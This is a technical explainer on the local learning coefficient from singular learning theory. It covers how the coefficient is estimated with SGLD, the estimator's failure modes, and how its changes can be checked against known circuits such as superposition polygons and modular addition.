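# Testing learning-coefficient measurements against known neural-network circuits

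## The learning coefficient, circuits and the claim that links them

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how far the weights of a trained neural network can move without making the network worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Since 2023 researchers have estimated the LLC at intervals during training and read its jumps and dips as signs that an internal mechanism has just formed. If that reading is sound, researchers could use the LLC to watch capabilities develop inside large models whose mechanisms are unknown. The obvious way to check it is to test it first on networks whose mechanisms are already known.

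### Weights, loss and volume

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A toy model can have a couple of dozen weights, and a language model can have billions. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as height over the space of all settings. This picture is called the loss landscape, and training moves downhill in it. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the downhill direction at each step from a small random batch of data.

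Some valleys in this landscape are pits, where a step in any direction leads uphill. Others have flat floors, where the weights can change without raising the loss. This freedom is called degeneracy, and neural networks have a lot of it. For example, in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

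The LLC puts a number on degeneracy by way of volume. Take a minimum of the loss, tolerate an excess of at most ε above it, and measure the volume V(ε) of the nearby weight settings that qualify. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in the law that V(ε) obeys as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. In most simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance falls, so a large region near the minimum stays within tolerance and the degeneracy is high. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the weights to half the error takes about λ extra bits. This is why λ is also called a complexity measure.

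Small cases need nothing beyond school algebra.

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss below ε | Volume shrinks like | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | an interval of half-width √ε | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| a sum of d squares, one per weight | a ball of radius √ε in d dimensions | ε^(d/2) | d/2 |
| (u + v)² | a strip around the line v = −u, its width proportional to √ε | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | an interval of half-width ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
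| no dependence on u | every u | constant | 0 |
| u²v⁴ | a cross around the two axes | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) introduces the idea with the loss (u + v)². This loss has two weights, but the data constrain only their sum, so the LLC is 1/2 rather than the 1 that a count of weights would suggest. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions add, so u² + v⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Contributions do not add when the terms are multiplied, as in u²v⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues. Its low-loss region is a cross, and the LLC is 1/4, set by the wider arm along v = 0, where the loss rises more slowly. All second derivatives of u²v⁴ are zero at the origin, so judging by curvature alone would suggest that both weights are free there and that the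 LLC is 0.

Steepness affects the constant c but not λ, so 100u² has the same LLC as u². More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter the LLC, whereas rescaling the weights changes the usual curvature measures. However, λ describes a limit at an exact minimum of the loss averaged over a particular data distribution. A network halfway through training is probably not at a minimum, and nobody can directly measure volumes in a million dimensions. Researchers therefore estimate the LLC by sampling weight settings near the trained ones and averaging the loss, and this estimate can differ from the true value.

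### Fit against complexity

The LLC matters in Watanabe's theory because it governs what a Bayesian learner does. Such a learner never settles on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all of them, in proportion to a prior and to how well each setting explains the n data points seen so far. The share that falls to a given valley has two factors. The fit at the valley floor contributes exp(−nL), where L is the loss there. The room near the floor contributes a volume, and only settings within about 1/n of the minimum count towards it, because anything worse loses its probability exponentially fast. By the volume law with ε = 1/n, that room is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the valley:

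F ≈ nL + λ log n

The omitted terms grow more slowly than log n. The valley with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Because nL grows much faster than λ log n, a valley with a small λ but a mediocre fit can hold more probability than a better-fitting one when n is small, but must hold less once n is large enough.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. In one solution the weights form a pentagon, with loss 0.06874 and LLC 7. In another they form a hexagon, with loss 0.04819 and LLC 8.5. At n = 100, the hexagon's lower loss counts 100 × 0.02055, about 2.1, in its favor, and its higher LLC counts 1.5 × log 100, about 6.9, against it, so the Bayesian posterior favors the pentagon. At n = 1,000 the two terms are 20.6 and 10.4, so the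 posterior favors the hexagon. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch near n = 600, and when they sampled from the posterior they found it between 600 and 700.

SGD, by contrast, holds one setting of the weights at a time and moves it in small steps. As training proceeds, the number of steps grows, while the dataset usually stays fixed. A valley that holds most of the posterior probability may lie behind a ridge that SGD never crosses. Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon during SGD training, and they write that Bayesian transitions and training transitions need not be related. They propose only a weaker hypothesis, that the transitions which do occur in training have Bayesian counterparts. Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's co-authors, likewise tells Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that applying the Bayesian picture to training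 is a prediction to check empirically and that no theorem supports it.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a partial result on the missing link. He acknowledges that there is little prior reason to expect SGD to favour degenerate solutions, then studies an idealized version of SGD, a random motion that starts at zero loss and has equal noise in every direction. In the limit of a very small learning rate, the candidate dynamics he derives drift along the zero-loss set towards points with lower LLC, and the pull grows without bound close to them. He does not prove that the random motion converges to this limit. The argument also requires a smoothness in the loss function that rules out ReLU networks, and it does not cover more realistic kinds of noise. The theory therefore gives a reason to look at the LLC during training, but it is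 far from guaranteeing how the LLC will behave.

### What a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the parts of a trained network compute its answers. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation, together with the quantities the parts pass on. In a network that closes brackets, one such quantity might be the number of brackets still open.

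This is hard to show. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as having moved from asking whether the network encodes some property, to whether a component causes some behaviour, to what algorithm connects input to output. Only an answer to the last question is reverse engineering in the full sense. Finding a quantity encoded in the network proves little by itself because, as Ji and colleagues point out, an observer can sometimes decode quantities that the network never uses. Interventions provide stronger evidence. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace a component's output and measure how much the predictions worsen. Standards of proof vary. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network sufficient to produce the behaviour, which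 leaves open whether other parts could produce it too.

At best, reverse engineering establishes that certain parts of one network compute a certain thing in a certain way on certain inputs. It does not establish how far the finding generalizes, and *Position* (2026) criticizes most work in the field for this gap. A circuit found in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, may or may not exist in GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from another random seed, or at an earlier training step. The uncertainty about training steps matters most here, because testing whether the LLC changes when a circuit forms requires knowing when it formed, and a wiring diagram of the finished network does not show that.

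### Four versions of the claim

Ji and colleagues give the most direct argument for why a volume in weight space should be related to circuits. If much of the output depends on a component, removing it should do a lot of damage, and small changes to its weights should raise the loss quickly, so only a small volume of its weights should keep the loss low. Part of this argument is exact. Shifting a component's weights gives the same predictions as leaving the weights alone and adding the resulting change in output to the component's original output. A change of weights is therefore an intervention on the component, although an ablation removes the whole output and the LLC concerns very small changes.

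Proponents tend to state the link loosely. The geometry "often reflects" a network's internal structure, in the words of *The Loss Kernel* (2025). Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, propose that development and degeneracy are deeply linked. No experiment could contradict either statement. At least four sharper claims hide inside them:

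- (a) The LLC changes when a circuit forms.
- (b) The LLC changes only when a circuit forms.
- (c) The value of the LLC reflects how complex the circuit is.
- (d) The LLC can locate the circuit, by pointing to the components that make it up.

Claim (a) fails if a circuit forms and the LLC doesn't change. For a whole network, the claim probably has to be restricted to big circuits, because the LLC sums over everything the network is learning at once. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to show, such as the arrival of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. If the LLC didn't change when a minor circuit formed, that would therefore be only weak evidence against their view, and a change when a major circuit forms is little evidence about minor ones.

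Claim (b) is about false alarms, and its strict form already looks wrong. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, and each change lowered the LLC estimate, with no apparent circuit to account for it. In a small transformer trained on regression problems, Hoogland and colleagues saw the estimate fall while a large fraction of the weights in a normalization layer went to zero. They conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall. The collapse is a change of structure, but hardly the formation of a circuit. A more useful question is how often the estimate changes when no circuit forms. Answering it requires negative controls, meaning training runs or components in which researchers know that no circuit formed.

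A measure could identify exactly when circuits form and still fail (c). Lau and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, partly in reply to a critic, Joar Skalse. Their model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. If the true function is the lookup table, the minimum is at w = 0, where the squared error grows like w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. If it is the simple function, the minimum is at w = 1, where the error grows quadratically and the LLC is 1/2. The simple function therefore has the higher LLC, because the LLC measures how complex a solution is to implement in this particular model. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived; in a real network the weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in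 favour of (c) in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. In a two-layer language model, they found that heads running simple algorithms tended to end with lower estimates than heads that memorize common phrases, though they claim only that the order of such estimates is reliable, not the values.

A single number for the whole network cannot satisfy (d). That requires a refined LLC, which lets only one component's weights vary, uses a chosen kind of data, or both. Ji and colleagues ask two questions: whether geometric measurements rank components as interventions do at a given checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), and whether the two change at the same times across checkpoints. A measure can pass the timing test without showing which components belong to the circuit. For example, if the refined LLC of every component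 rose when the circuit formed, the timing would match, but the measure would not distinguish the circuit's components from the others.

### Up or down

None of the four claims fixes which way the LLC should move, and it can go either way.

When a network adds structure, it starts using weights that were idle, and the LLC rises. In Chen and colleagues' example, the hexagon constrains two weights and a bias that the pentagon leaves free. Each of these three newly constrained directions adds 1/2, which raises the LLC from 7 for the pentagon to 8.5 for the hexagon. During training, they repeatedly saw a stepwise drop in the loss accompanied by a stepwise rise in the LLC estimate.

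When a simpler solution replaces a memorized one, the LLC should fall. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) followed small networks through grokking, in which a network generalizes to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy barely changed and accuracy on unseen data rose sharply.

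Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse of grokking in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their transformers first approximated a general method for regression problems. When the training set held an intermediate number of distinct tasks, they then moved towards a solution specialized to those tasks. The specialized solution was more accurate on the training distribution and more complex as measured by the LLC, so the network became worse at new tasks as its complexity rose.

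The free-energy formula suggests a rule of thumb: while the loss is still falling, that drop can offset a rise in λ; once the loss is flat, only a fall in λ lowers the free energy. All three cases fit this rule. But SGD does not necessarily minimize free energy, and the rule does not obviously cover all results. In a small language model, Hoogland and colleagues saw the estimate of λ fall during the stage when the first parts of a known circuit were forming, and they call a full theoretical account of such falls an open problem.

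LLC estimates change considerably over a training run, so a researcher who counts either a rise or a fall near the right step as confirmation of claim (a) will almost always find it. Before measuring, the researcher therefore has to predict which weights the circuit will constrain or free, whether the LLC should rise or fall as a result, and between which checkpoints the change should occur. Where the exact solutions are known, as with the pentagon and the hexagon, the prediction can also include the size of the change.

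## Estimating the coefficient and calibrating the estimator

An LLC estimate can be too high or too low, and some of its errors change during training in ways that could be mistaken for a circuit forming.

### From draws to an estimate

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses the volume law, which implies that near a minimum with LLC λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The estimator samples weight settings with probability proportional to exp(−nβe), which favors low loss. Here n is the number of data points and β is called the inverse temperature. The average excess loss of the samples is λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. For example, at nβ = 100, samples near a minimum with λ = 8.5 have an average excess loss of 0.085.

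The draws also have to stay in the valley around the trained weights w\*. Lau and colleagues therefore add a pull back towards w\*, with a localization strength γ, and draw from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is the loss on the training data. Earlier methods mostly measured the coefficient of the whole landscape. In a large network, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out, the sampler would then have to find the lowest valleys first, which is far harder.

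To draw from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent:

1. Start at the checkpoint w\* and record its loss.
2. Take a random batch of data and change the weights by Δw = (η/2)[−nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise. Here η is the step size, ∇L_batch is the gradient of the loss on the batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every direction.
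3. Repeat this thousands of times. Discard the early steps, called the burn-in, while the loss is still climbing from its starting value. Average the loss over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the draws − L(w\*))

Each step costs about as much as a training step. The result depends on several settings.

| Setting | Role | If too small | If too large |
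|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | length of each move | the chain barely leaves w\*; estimate near 0 | numerical errors; estimate too high, or the chain blows up |
| nβ | preference for low loss | shallow directions hardly count | the chain needs smaller steps |
| Localization strength γ | pull towards w\* | the chain may wander into another valley | the pull drowns out the loss |
| Chain length | time to explore | loss still climbing; estimate too low | wasted computation |
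| Burn-in | removes the initial climb | low early losses drag the average down | few draws remain |
| Number of chains | independent repeats | no check that runs agree | wasted computation |

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that the estimate then approaches the true value as n grows. With a million data points, this makes nβ about 72,000. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a much smaller nβ of 300 when sampling around a reward model, a network that scores chatbot answers, to measure a related quantity. The 1/log n rule would have given about 6,600 for the 74,508 training examples.

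According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. They tune it using an acceptance probability, roughly how often an exact sampler would have accepted the proposed moves, and aim for 0.90 to 0.95. A lower value indicates numerical error and means the step should be smaller, although their printed guide mistakenly gives the opposite direction. They lengthen the chain until the loss is flat, and in their main experiments they kept only the last tenth of each chain. Cullen and colleagues say four to eight chains are typical. For sampling, Ji and colleagues cite DevInterp 2.0, a software package that William Snell and others released in 2026.

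A researcher who tries many settings could stop at the one that shows a transition in the expected place. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of choosing settings only by signs of sampler health, without looking at the quantity being measured. However, it does not systematically test how much other settings would have changed the results.

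Existing theory does not establish how accurate these estimates are, so they have to be tested against known values. Watanabe's theorem assumes a perfect sampler and a bounded region, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that it still holds when a softer pull replaces the boundary. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD has been proven to converge when the step size shrinks over time. In practice, researchers usually keep the step size constant, which leaves a permanent bias. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) adds that the existing proofs restrict how fast the gradient may grow with distance, and shows that even very simple networks with degenerate minima violate this restriction.

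### The quadratic case

If the loss is exactly quadratic, a perfect sampler returns a value that we can work out by hand. Ji and colleagues give the formula:

λ̂ = ½ Σ tμ/(1 + tμ)

The sum runs over independent directions in weight space, and μ is the curvature of the loss in each direction. The settings affect the sum only through t = nβ/γ, which is the inverse temperature nβ times the squared radius 1/γ. The radius is how far the draws would spread in each direction if only the pull constrained them.

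Suppose the loss has curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0 along three directions. Moving along either of the first two raises the loss and moving along the third doesn't change it, so the true LLC is 1.

| t | Curvature 10 adds | Curvature 0.1 adds | Curvature 0 adds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

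A direction counts in full only if its curvature is well above 1/t, and it counts as almost free if its curvature is well below 1/t. When t is very small, the estimate is t/2 times the sum of the curvatures, so it gives no more information than the Hessian trace, a much simpler measure. When t is large, the estimate counts constrained directions, as intended, but the count stops growing with t only if there is a clear gap in curvature between shallow directions and free ones. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, so the quadratic part of the estimate kept growing as they raised t.

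SGLD adds further errors. Ji and colleagues also derive the estimate from a finite run on a quadratic loss, assuming exact gradients and averaging over every step. For the three directions above, with nβ = 100, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0004, their formula gives 0.63 after 100 steps, 0.91 after 1,000 steps and 1.01 in the long run. The two shorter runs give lower values because the chain has not had time to spread along the shallow direction. The long run exceeds the 0.95 of a perfect sampler because its steps are rather coarse for the steep direction. Its estimate is close to the true value only because this error happens to cancel the one from localization. With a step size ten times larger, the chain would diverge.

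### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear steps between them. The whole network is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of the series. Many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the network's minima are highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic networks for which theoretical values are available.

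Lau and colleagues built random deep linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million weights, generated data from each, and ran the estimator at the weights that had generated the data. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, both at these weights and at weights found by training the networks with SGD. The largest class contained 54 networks, with up to 40 hidden layers.

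This is the best evidence that the estimator works at scale, but it has two weaknesses. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the global minima of a network, whereas Lau and colleagues sampled around an arbitrary one, so they were comparing their estimates with a lower bound, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. Lau and colleagues also say that their advice on settings comes largely from experience with deep linear networks, so the good fit may partly reflect tuning on networks whose LLCs were already known.

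Hitchcock and Hoogland solved the lower-bound problem by constructing minima whose own LLC they could compute exactly. They built maximally degenerate "special" points in networks of up to 100 million weights, and less degenerate "generic" points in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. They tried five samplers over a range of step sizes, and each had some step size at which its average error was about zero. For plain SGLD, though, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, two variants that adapt the step to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

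The error also depended on the kind of minimum. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones, while the two adaptive variants gave estimates that were too high at generic points. This matters for tracking circuits because if a network moved from a generic point to a special one, the LLC would fall, and SGLD would probably overestimate the fall.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a small language model, where nobody knows the true values. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed obviously, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates. That difference is a good reason to prefer RMSProp-SGLD for circuit tests.

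### Low-rank factorization and polynomials

A simpler check uses networks with two weight matrices. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained networks that map d = 100 inputs to r hidden units and then to 100 outputs. Such a network has 2dr weights. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible r × r matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so r² directions in weight space are unconstrained. The remaining 2dr − r² directions each add 1/2 to the LLC, which is therefore r(2d − r)/2, or −0.5r² + 100r for d = 100.

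Lakkapragada estimated the LLC at 20 ranks between 1 and 100 and fitted a quadratic with the terms −0.429r² + 87.342r. He calls this a clean match. The shape is right, but the coefficients are 14% and 13% too small, so the estimates are roughly an eighth too low, ignoring any constant term. The quadratic formula predicts such a shortfall whenever some constrained directions are too shallow for the estimator's settings.

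The estimates in his other test were less accurate. He fitted polynomials of degree d, with d from 1 to 1,000, to 500 data points whose inputs lay between −1 and 1 or in one of two narrower intervals. A polynomial has no redundant coefficients, so he expected an LLC of d/2 (strictly (d + 1)/2, counting the constant term). The estimates were below this, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates degeneracy, because polynomials with different coefficients might agree on the interval.

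Two distinct polynomials of degree d cannot agree on a whole interval, because their difference has at most d roots. The true LLC is therefore (d + 1)/2 on every interval, however narrow.

The quadratic formula explains the shortfall better, and it applies exactly here because the squared error is a quadratic function of the coefficients. When inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the tenth power of x never exceeds 0.001, so changing its coefficient hardly changes the output. If the inputs are evenly spread, the curvature in that direction is about 0.0000001. Lakkapragada set γ to 1, and at the standard temperature 500 data points make t about 80, so only directions with curvature well above 1/80 contribute fully to the estimate. The coefficients' individual contributions add up to less than 1.5 at any degree, and Ji and colleagues prove that the joint estimate cannot exceed such a sum. The true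 value at degree 1,000 is 500.5. Narrower intervals shrink the high powers further, so the formula also predicts the trend Lakkapragada saw.

The small dataset also has an effect, because 500 data points cannot determine 1,001 coefficients. At the highest degrees, the training loss is therefore flat in some directions, even though the loss over the full distribution is not. Neither effect is related to degeneracy in the theory's sense, so a low estimate can simply mean that many weights have very little effect on the loss.

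### Signs of failure

The estimator assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum, and checkpoints from the middle of training rarely are. Suppose that in one direction the loss is ½(u − b)², so that a checkpoint at u = 0 lies a distance b from the minimum. The true LLC is 1/2 wherever the checkpoint is. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a formula from Ji and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Distance b from the minimum | Estimate |
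|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | −1.50 |

The draws spread by about 0.1 in this direction, so the estimate turns negative once the checkpoint is further from the minimum than the draws typically are. Because a true LLC is never negative, *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as evidence that the chain found a sizeable region of lower loss and that the checkpoint was not a minimum.

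The 0.37 estimate is more likely to mislead because it looks normal. As training brings this network closer to the minimum, the estimate will rise from 0.37 to 0.50 even though the degeneracy hasn't changed. Someone looking for a circuit could easily mistake that rise for new structure.

Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the usual loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is a minimum by construction. The change slightly alters what the estimate measures, which is now how tightly the network's current predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions fit the data.

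A chain that starts at a true local minimum can still move to a region of lower loss. A smaller step, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the starting point makes this less likely, but Lau and colleagues warn that taking these changes too far may leave the chain exploring too little or let the pull outweigh the loss. In their image-classifier experiments, they chose one group of settings for each set of runs and manually removed negative and divergent results, which they report were rare.

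Chains can also fail without producing a negative estimate. If the loss is still rising slowly when sampling ends, the estimate may be much too low. Spikes in the loss suggest that the step size is too large. A chain may also leave the region it should describe. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD under standard settings moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions.

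Finally, the estimate may depend on the sampler's settings. Cullen and colleagues varied only these settings on one trained model and found that the estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at every step size they tried, although the true LLC does not depend on γ. They conclude that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that anyone comparing two estimates must use the same settings for both. The obvious check is to test many settings, but this takes a lot of compute for large models. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours to compute their related measure for a single model with nine billion weights.

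### Trusting only the order

Many researchers therefore claim only that a higher estimate means a higher LLC when the settings are the same, though the values themselves may be wrong. Lau and colleagues take this position for their image classifiers, whose true LLCs are unknown. Ranking the estimates correctly would be enough for most circuit tests, which check whether the LLC rose or fell between two checkpoints.

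There is some evidence that LLC estimates can preserve the correct order even when their values are wrong. Lakkapragada's factorization estimates were too low by a similar proportion at most ranks, which leaves their order intact. Hitchcock and Hoogland directly measured how often pairs of estimates came out in the right order, and found that RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD did better than the other samplers, over a wider range of step sizes. But the networks they compared differed in depth and width, so many pairs probably had very different LLCs. Two checkpoints from the same training run may have much closer LLCs, which would make their order easier to get wrong.

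The quadratic formula also shows how using identical settings for two networks can rank them in the wrong order. If network A has one constrained direction, with curvature 10, and network B has two, each with curvature 0.1, their true LLCs are 1/2 and 1. At t = 1 the estimates are 0.45 for A and 0.09 for B, so A looks more complex. At t = 100 they are 0.50 and 0.91, which is the correct order.

The same thing can happen within one training run. If every curvature falls by half, the estimate falls too, even though the number of constrained directions hasn't changed. Keeping the settings fixed doesn't prevent this, but repeating the measurement at several values of t, with chains that pass the checks above, can help detect it. A rise between two checkpoints probably came from higher curvature if it shrinks or reverses as t grows, and more likely from a change in the number of constrained directions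 if it persists.

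## Three known circuits and how to date their formation

To test the LLC against a circuit, researchers have to date the circuit's formation without using the loss landscape. Otherwise they would only be comparing two measures of the landscape. They understand three circuits well enough to do this: the polygons in a toy model of superposition, the trigonometric circuit for modular addition, and the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns in text.

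### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

A feature is some property of the input, and a layer with two dimensions has room for two features at right angles. Networks can store more features than that by letting them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic built a toy model to study it. The network squeezes its input x through a narrow layer, and training rewards it for restoring x on the other side:

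output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W maps the inputs to the hidden layer, its transpose Wᵀ maps the hidden layer back to the input dimensions, and b is a list of constants called biases. Chen and colleagues study a version with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, in which each training example has only one active input, with a strength between 0 and 1.

We can draw each input's column in W as an arrow in the plane. When input j is active at strength μ, output i is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ). If two arrows are less than 90° apart, the product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive and activity in one input can leak into the other's output. If they are more than 90° apart, the product is negative and the ReLU removes the leak.

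Solving Chen and colleagues' equations for the hexagon gives six arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. When one input is active at strength 1, its own output is 1.13, the outputs of its two neighbors are 0.25, and the other three outputs are zero. The negative bias keeps the neighbors' outputs small, but inputs weaker than about 0.35 produce no output. In the pentagon, five arrows stand 72° apart and the sixth has length zero, so the network does not represent that input.

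Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. During training, the loss often plateaus while the arrows stay in one arrangement, then drops as they move to another. A researcher can date such a transition by comparing the arrows' lengths, their angles and the biases with those of the known polygons at every checkpoint.

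A simpler method is to count the arrows of appreciable length. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, do this with the participation ratio, an effective count based on the lengths s of the arrows:

r = (Σ s²)² / Σ s⁴

This measure is 5 for the pentagon and 6 for the hexagon. If the sixth arrow has grown to half the length of the others, it is 5.4. The rank of W, another common measure of how much a network represents, doesn't distinguish the two polygons because it is 2 for both.

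But counting arrows can miss an event. In the ordinary pentagon, the sixth output is always zero. If its bias rises to 1/12, the average value of the sixth input, that output becomes a constant best guess and the loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.06180. The theoretical LLC rises by 1.5, as much as it does in the transition to the hexagon, but no arrow moves. A researcher who tracked only the arrows would mistake a correct LLC signal for a false alarm.

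This is the firmest of the three ground truths because it rests on proofs about the loss function, but it applies only to tiny networks. Guo and colleagues found a different pattern in networks with 10,000 features, where narrow networks represent some features and drop the rest, while wide ones represent them all.

### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but it generalized to the others only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. From the finished weights, they worked out this algorithm:

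1. Turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and store the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. Add the two angles x and y with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle of c. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.
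4. Add up the scores from several frequencies. They all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere, which is called interference.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, each unit is 51.4° at frequency 1, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The sum is 462.9°, or 102.9° after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 2. Frequency 2 doubles every angle.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
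|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They turned these two ablations into measures they could apply at any checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the training loss without the key frequencies, so it shows how much the network's fit depends on the circuit.

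| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew gradually for 8,000 epochs while the test loss barely changed. Test loss stayed high because the memorized solution still interfered with the answers on unseen pairs. It dropped once weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, had removed the memorized solution. A researcher who dated the circuit by test accuracy would mistake an LLC change at epoch 5,000 for a false alarm.

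Fourier concentration gives yet another date. It is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier-transformed weights, which measures how unequally the weights are spread across frequencies. In this network it rose sharply during cleanup, so it mainly dates the removal of the memorized solution.

A researcher can compute restricted and excluded loss only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this weakness as typical of progress measures. Such measures can therefore overlook structure that the network built and later dropped. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the embedding (the first layer) had six strong frequencies, but later layers made significant use of only five.

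*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't require a list of frequencies. The measure is the reciprocal of the participation ratio of a neuron's Fourier magnitudes, and it approaches 1 as the neuron settles on a single frequency. In the paper's two-layer networks, each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies. The one that eventually dominates tends to start out strong, with its phases in the input and output weights already well matched.

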